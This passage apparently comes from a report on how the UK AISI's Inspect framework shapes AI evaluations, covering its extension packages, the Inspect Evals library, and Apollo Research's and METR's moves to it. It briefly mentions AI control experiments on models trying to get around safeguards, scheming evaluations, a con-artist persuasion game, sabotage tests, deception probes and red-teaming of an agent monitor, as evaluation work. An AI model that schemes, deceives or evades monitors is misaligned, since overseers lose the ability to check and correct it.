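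Some of Inspect's services also work less well on a range. Checkpointing, for example, covers the agent's own sandbox, but an attacker's progress also depends on the state of all the other machines. If a fault interrupts a run, the team may have to start again and lose many hours of work. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours.

AISI may also be trying to standardise how these tests define their goals. The name of its new `range_goal` type suggests reusable ways to specify what a model has to achieve on a network, such as control of a particular machine. This could make scoring more consistent between ranges, though somebody would still have to build the network.

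This evidence fits the resources view best. The steering view predicts that teams will stick to single-container challenges, which take far fewer resources to build, but AISI moved away from them while developing Inspect. It could do this because it had government funding, specialist staff and help from SpecterOps. A smaller team could rent a ready-made range from a company like SpecterOps, if it could afford one, or it could run another capture-the-flag benchmark the same day.

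## Whether the extension points are used in practice

UK AISI's *Extensions* describes five extension points, places where outside code can add to Inspect: sandboxes, connections to models, approvers that allow or block a model's tool calls, storage systems, and hooks, which run extra code at set moments such as the start of a sample. An extension is an ordinary Python package, and Inspect finds it automatically after installation.

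If teams often use these extension points to build unusual assessments, that supports the flexibility view. The steering view predicts that teams mostly use them to run standard tests more conveniently.

### Four levels of use

"Our team uses Inspect" can mean very different things, so it helps to separate four levels.

| Level | What the team relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect's built-in parts only | The SimpleQA test of short factual questions |
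| 2 | A published extension | A Petri audit |
| 3 | Its own code inside a solver or scorer | The test that gives the model a hint when it asks for one |
| 4 | Software outside the framework | The eight-week biology trial |

The level an assessment requires can change. Backlund and Petersson worked at level 3 when they wrote their own code to give the *Vending-Bench* agent a sub-agent. They then published that code as a package, so other teams that want a sub-agent can work at level 2.

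Level 3 counts as use, but it is a poor measure of how well an assessment fits Inspect. The hint test needs a few extra lines of code, and Inspect does everything else. At the other extreme, a solver could start a separate program, wait a week and read one number from a file. Inspect would record a finished sample with a score, despite contributing almost nothing. To tell these cases apart, we have to check which of Inspect's services the test still uses.

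Levels 2 and 4 are more informative. Someone who publishes an extension expects other people to need it, and a team that works outside the framework has decided or assumed that Inspect wouldn't help enough.

### Counting the public extensions

UK AISI's *Inspect Integrations* listed five packages in June 2025. The list had 20 by February 2026, and the newest version, *Inspect Extensions* from June 2026, has 26.

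| Type | February 2026 | Of these, by AISI or Meridian Labs | June 2026 | Of these, by AISI or Meridian Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Analysis | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Frameworks | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Tools | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Evaluation collections | 3 | 2 | Moved elsewhere | |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 26 | 14 |

The totals understate the growth because AISI removed the evaluation collections from the list between February and June. Without them, the February list had 17 packages, of which AISI and Meridian Labs wrote 11, or 65%. By June their share had fallen to 54%. Packages by other people doubled, from 6 to 12, even though Petri left that group when Anthropic handed it to Meridian Labs.

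Nine packages are new since February, and outsiders wrote seven of them. Two are sandboxes, for Podman containers and Vagrant virtual machines. Two others track experiments and look up model prices. METR's Hawk runs evaluations on cloud computers, and CJE corrects the scores that judge models give. All six help people run or analyse tests they could already write.

The seventh, Linux Arena from Redwood Research, comes closest to a new kind of assessment. It supports experiments in AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. But AISI already had a package for such experiments, Control Arena, and the two have identical descriptions in the list.

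Neither the February nor the June list has a package for human trials, model internals or worlds with several agents. But the lists are incomplete. They leave out the sub-agent package from *Vending-Bench*, the extension of Petri to several targets, and vLLM-Lens, which gives Inspect access to activations, though all three are public. I would therefore not conclude much from the absence of white-box and multi-agent packages. I would give more weight to the absence of a package for human trials, since nobody seems to have published an Inspect extension for them anywhere.

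The sandbox interface is clearly the most used of the five extension points, with eight packages. None of the other 18 packages seems to be mainly a model connection, an approver or a storage system. Experiment trackers are a natural use for hooks, while several of the analysis packages only need finished logs.

The list is also six months old. In October 2026, AISI changed Inspect to support separate packages for sentinel monitors and cyber ranges, so the next version of the list may look less conventional.

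### Why the makers write so many of them

Authorship is even more concentrated than the table suggests. PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, lists 15 projects under the account of Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, including the packages behind nine of the 26 extensions on the June list. Other people also contribute to these packages, but with so many tied to one person's account, the list is weak evidence of a large independent community.

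One reply is that this shows responsiveness, not disuse, because if AISI and Meridian Labs quickly build whatever users ask for, users have no reason to write extensions themselves. There is good evidence that the two organisations respond quickly. Apollo Research often got answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and several times a feature it had asked for was ready the next morning. An AISI engineer said that bug reports and requests from users of its evaluation library had helped guide Inspect's development.

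I find this reply convincing for agent tests. Apollo Research chose Inspect partly because its needs overlapped with AISI's, and a maker will build a feature sooner if it needs the feature itself. The reply is less convincing for a team that runs laboratory trials or studies a simulated society, because its requests would compete with those of the many more users who test agents. Such a team may also never ask for a feature if it doesn't think Inspect is relevant.

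We also can't judge from the makers' extensions how hard it is for others to write one. When Meridian Labs or AISI needs something for an extension that Inspect lacks, its own developers can change Inspect. AISI did this when it reserved a name inside Inspect for the goals of its cyber-range package. An outsider has to persuade the maintainers to make the change or find a way around the problem.

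The seven new packages from outside are therefore better evidence than the 14 from Inspect's makers, because they show that people with no control over Inspect can extend it, at least where the extension point is well defined. They aren't evidence that outsiders can extend it for assessments with no obvious extension point, such as a trial with two groups of volunteers.

### The library of ready-made evaluations

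Most people probably encounter Inspect through Inspect Evals, a library of evaluations that anyone can run. AISI created it with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, and Arcadia Impact, which maintained it at first. It had more than 70 evaluations in July 2025, when Abbas and colleagues sorted them into nine categories: agents, assistants, coding, cybersecurity, knowledge, mathematics, multimodal tests, reasoning and safeguards.

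A later, undated version of UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* has 109 evaluations in 12 categories. It drops the agents category and adds categories for scheming, bias, personality and writing. Knowledge and reasoning still account for 41 evaluations, compared with 15 for safeguards, 10 for cybersecurity and 6 for scheming.

A few of these tests involve more than one party, such as a game in which a "con-artist" model tries to persuade another model to donate money. Nothing in the library reads activations or is a human trial, although human trials are unlikely to appear in a shared library of automated tests.

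The library's selection criteria may matter more than its software. Abbas and colleagues gave priority to evaluations that other researchers had cited, that came from well-known groups, and that had clear methods and existing results to compare with. They also preferred agent tests to plain questions and tried to fill gaps in coverage. These rules are sensible for a library, but a new kind of assessment has few citations and no existing results to compare with, so it would tend to be left out even if Inspect could run it easily. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library could create "evaluation monocultures" that miss important capabilities.

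### One adapter, dozens of coding tests

The clearest sign of steering comes from Inspect Harbor, a package that lets Inspect run tests from Harbor, another evaluation framework, without anyone rewriting each test. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue from June 2026, combines these tests with those from Inspect Evals.

| Category | From Inspect Evals | From Harbor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 18 | 54 | 72 |
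| Safeguards | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Cybersecurity | 13 | 1 | 14 |

Coding tests outnumber safeguard tests in the catalogue by more than three to one, but without Harbor there would be slightly more safeguard tests than coding tests. Several of the 54 are versions of the same benchmark, so the real difference is smaller but still large.

We would expect this if people add whatever is easiest. Harbor's tests already had a model working in a container, so one adapter could bring in all of them. There is no similar collection of laboratory trials or white-box audits that an adapter could bring in.

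However, the catalogue didn't lose any safety tests when it gained the coding ones. In the hypothetical example of a team with 24 weeks, benchmarks displaced trials because both used the same people's time, but the extra coding tests took up almost nobody's time. The resulting catalogue could still influence a newcomer who picks tests from it, but that effect is weaker than the one the steering view depends on.

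### Keeping the library working

Even tests that fit Inspect well take a lot of work to maintain. Abbas and colleagues found that published code often had bugs and that papers left out details such as model settings. Volunteers converted benchmarks in groups that ran for five weeks, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. They then checked that results were within 5% of the published ones, often on only part of the data because costs were capped at $100.

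A check on so little data raises many false alarms. Suppose a correct copy of a benchmark has a true pass rate of 50%, the published score is also 50%, and somebody tests the copy on 100 questions. By chance alone, the result will differ from the published score by more than five percentage points about 27% of the time, and an engineer would then have to look for a mistake that doesn't exist.

Staff were also scarce. Arcadia Impact (2025) appealed for $50,000 that autumn, when the library had more than 90 evaluations. It had asked AISI to fund three full-time-equivalent staff, but its budget covered only 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and review contributions promptly. Arcadia Impact had reason to stress these problems because it was asking for money, but the staffing figures are specific enough to take seriously.

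Arcadia Impact had also collected complaints from six users at AISI and two at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The users didn't fully trust the evaluations and repeated the quality checks themselves. They had trouble running hundreds of copies at once, and an update to other software could break an evaluation or change its behaviour without warning. They often had to edit an evaluation's source code to change its solver, scorer or sandbox.

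This last complaint bears on the flexibility view. Inspect allows any solver, but a particular evaluation may not make its solver easy to swap. Turning a standard test into something unusual can then take a lot of work at level 3, even though the framework is flexible. All eight people who complained were already users, so their answers can't show what kept others away.

According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, by 2026 Inspect Evals contained more than 120 evaluations with over 200 runnable tasks, and keeping them all compatible in a single package had become too difficult. Since 8 May, people have kept new evaluations in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points to them. Quality checks now mostly inform users instead of blocking submissions.

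The register makes evaluations easier to share, but every listed evaluation must depend on Inspect and use its `@task` marker. A laboratory trial can meet these conditions only through a pointless wrapper. These conditions are reasonable for a register of Inspect evaluations, and would become a problem only if funders or governments treated the register as a catalogue of all the safety assessments worth running.

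UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, keeps the existing evaluations and names the London nonprofit Generality Labs as the maintainer. Generality Labs now accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance, and asks everyone else to report problems and upload logs.

### Apollo Research gives up its own framework

Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of samples on its own small framework before it tried Inspect for three months. It wanted to share tests and the cost of infrastructure with other teams. Inspect also had features that Apollo Research's framework lacked, including web browsing tools and a mode in which a person approves the model's actions.

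Apollo Research was sceptical of Inspect at first. It expected to spend weeks converting its old tests and fixing the bugs this would introduce. It also disagreed with Inspect's choice not to prioritise type safety, as its own framework did. Type safety means catching mistakes before a test runs, such as passing text to code that expects a number. During the trial, Apollo Research ran into various other problems but decided that none of them was fundamental.

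Apollo Research seems to have changed its mind as much because of Inspect's developers as because of the software. It came to believe that they would take its needs seriously and maintain Inspect for at least a few years. A team deciding today would have to judge that again, because Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, and AISI now shares the development with it.

Apollo Research then committed to building all its new evaluations in Inspect. Because Apollo had a working alternative and had tried both, its choice is strong evidence that Inspect suits large agent tests. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of assessment.

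### METR moves from Vivaria

METR built Vivaria in 2023 to run AI agents and study how to get the best performance out of them. Vivaria was a web application that the whole organisation shared, whereas Inspect was mainly a command-line tool whose users sent each other logs. METR now recommends Inspect for new projects (METR, *Vivaria*) and is no longer putting much work into new Vivaria features.

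Vivaria and Inspect had different strengths. METR's *Comparison with Inspect*, last updated in August 2024, lists eight features that Vivaria had and Inspect didn't. Inspect now fully provides three of them.

| What Inspect lacked in August 2024 | Inspect in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human approval before an agent acts | Yes, for all tool calls or only selected ones |
| Limits on tokens, cost, time and actions | Yes, with limits on messages and model calls in place of actions |
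| Commands to start a test's environment without an agent, so that people can check or attempt it | Yes, with `human_cli` |
| Environments built from METR's own task format | METR runs its tasks in Inspect, but apparently not through a built-in feature |
| Going back to an earlier point, changing the agent and continuing from there | Partly: Petri can roll back a conversation, and a crashed sample can resume from a checkpoint |
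| Ratings, tags and comments on an agent's individual actions | Partly: reviewers can correct scores and tag whole logs |
| Agents that propose several actions and let a model choose | Apparently only with custom code |
| Asking such an agent for more options | Apparently only with custom code |

METR had expected Inspect to add human approval and token limits soon, and it did. This further supports the claim that Inspect's makers respond to users.

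Most of the features that are still missing, or only partly there, help a researcher examine an agent's decisions one at a time, by asking what else it might have done, rating the options or trying again from the same point. They matter less in a framework that runs thousands of samples automatically. METR switched anyway, perhaps because it needed them less as models improved, or because it has private code that replaces them. It isn't clear from METR's announcements whether either explanation is right.

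When a team moves from its own tool to a shared one, it is most likely to lose the features that few other teams want, which mildly steers what it builds. A researcher at METR can still write an agent that proposes several actions, but this now takes extra work, whereas Vivaria supported it directly.

METR also rebuilt two Vivaria features it had left behind, a shared website and a database of results, which Hawk now provides on top of Inspect. In 2024, METR had considered turning Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect, and Hawk does much the same job.

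### Did the scores change?

Changing the framework can change the result even when the tasks stay the same. To check for this, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured the time horizons of five models on the same tasks in both frameworks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
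|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o's estimate fell by about a third and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by about a third, but the uncertainty is much larger than these changes. The 95% interval for Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes. A more sensitive task-by-task comparison found significantly higher scores in Vivaria for GPT-4o and o3. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and agent code, which differed between Vivaria and Inspect.

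On METR's newer set of tasks, the differences almost disappeared. GPT-4o went from 6 minutes in Vivaria to 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 57, and o3 from 116 to 119. So the move probably did little harm to the measurements. The earlier result for o3 is still a warning, because someone comparing o3 in Vivaria with another model in Inspect could have mistaken a difference in agent code for a difference in ability.

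After the switch, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the code that lets them use tools. Others were so far behind the best models at release that new estimates were unlikely to change the trend. A team with a long series of results therefore has a good reason to stay with an old framework, even if a new one is better.

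### Teams that use something else

No team appears to have published an account of adopting Inspect and then leaving it. Several teams have built alternatives, mostly for reasons that concern groups of agents. Emde and colleagues wanted to record each agent's actions separately, and *SWARM* treats interactions between agents as its basic unit. *Safactory*'s developers wanted to disturb the environment during an attempt. Ai2 has its own workbench, olmo-eval.

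Other teams may never have considered Inspect. Hong and colleagues used a clinical-trial system because their study was much like a clinical trial, so their choice doesn't show that they rejected Inspect.

The cases described so far can be sorted by level.

| Kind of assessment | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trial | The eight-week biology trial | 4 |
| Red-teaming by people | The public prompt-injection competition | 4 |
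| Automated red-teaming | AISI's sabotage tests with Petri | 2 |
| White-box audit | A deception probe that uses vLLM-Lens | 2 and 3 |
| Team of agents | *Vending-Bench* | 3, later published for others |
| World with many agents | *SWARM* simulations | 4 |
| Tests on many machines | METR's agent tests on Hawk | 2 |

These examples aren't a random sample, so the number at each level means little, but the pattern makes sense. Teams have extended Inspect when a model attempts a task and the missing part is technical, such as access to activations or to more machines. They have built outside it when people take part in the assessment or when its subject is a whole group of agents.

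The white-box example is the weakest in the table. vLLM-Lens is a working extension, but its developers wrote the deception scorer as an illustration, and it isn't clear how many teams have used the package for an audit that influenced a decision.

METR's recent work suggests that an organisation can adopt Inspect without narrowing what it does. UK AISI quotes a METR engineer who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. Yet METR also lists a study of how AI affects experienced programmers' productivity, an investigation of a hacking incident involving AI agents, and a red-teaming exercise against OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. None of these looks like an ordinary Inspect task, though METR may have used Inspect for parts of them. METR is unusually well staffed, so a smaller group might find it harder to do both kinds of work.

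### How much adoption figures reveal

Inspect is popular. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to its code, and other governments had adopted it. Husain wrote a year earlier that many of the largest AI companies had chosen it, including Anthropic, DeepMind and the makers of Grok. An AISI researcher quoted by Arcadia Impact said that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals.

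These facts don't show at which level anyone uses Inspect. A company could run all its question-answering benchmarks in Inspect and do its red-teaming and white-box audits with private tools. Even AISI says only that Inspect powers "many" of its frontier evaluations, and doesn't say what runs the others. If developers and institutes reported the software used for each assessment along with its results, outsiders could properly fill in a table like the one above.

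Download counts wouldn't help much either, because the PyPI packages for the EC2 and Proxmox sandboxes are only placeholders that direct users to install the code from elsewhere. PyPI counts would therefore miss most use of these two extensions, which were built for unusually demanding tests.

### Evidence that is missing

Some extensions are private. In 2024, AISI had an internal library that let Inspect run environments in METR's format, and internal tools for managing many copies of Inspect at once. Inspect also has a setting that makes a run fail unless particular hooks are installed, which is mostly useful to an organisation with its own hooks. People therefore extend Inspect more than the public list shows, and teams are probably least willing to publish the code for the most sensitive assessments.

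Counting abandoned attempts would have the opposite effect, but teams rarely write about them. Apollo Research might have kept its old framework and announced nothing if its trial had gone badly.

The steering view depends most on assessments that nobody proposed, and these leave no record. Researchers could look for them by asking teams, before a model's release, which assessments they considered and why they rejected some. They could also compare the assessments Apollo Research and METR did in the years before and after they switched to Inspect. A fall in the share of unusual assessments would be some evidence of steering, but models changed so much in the same period that it would be hard to attribute the fall to Inspect.
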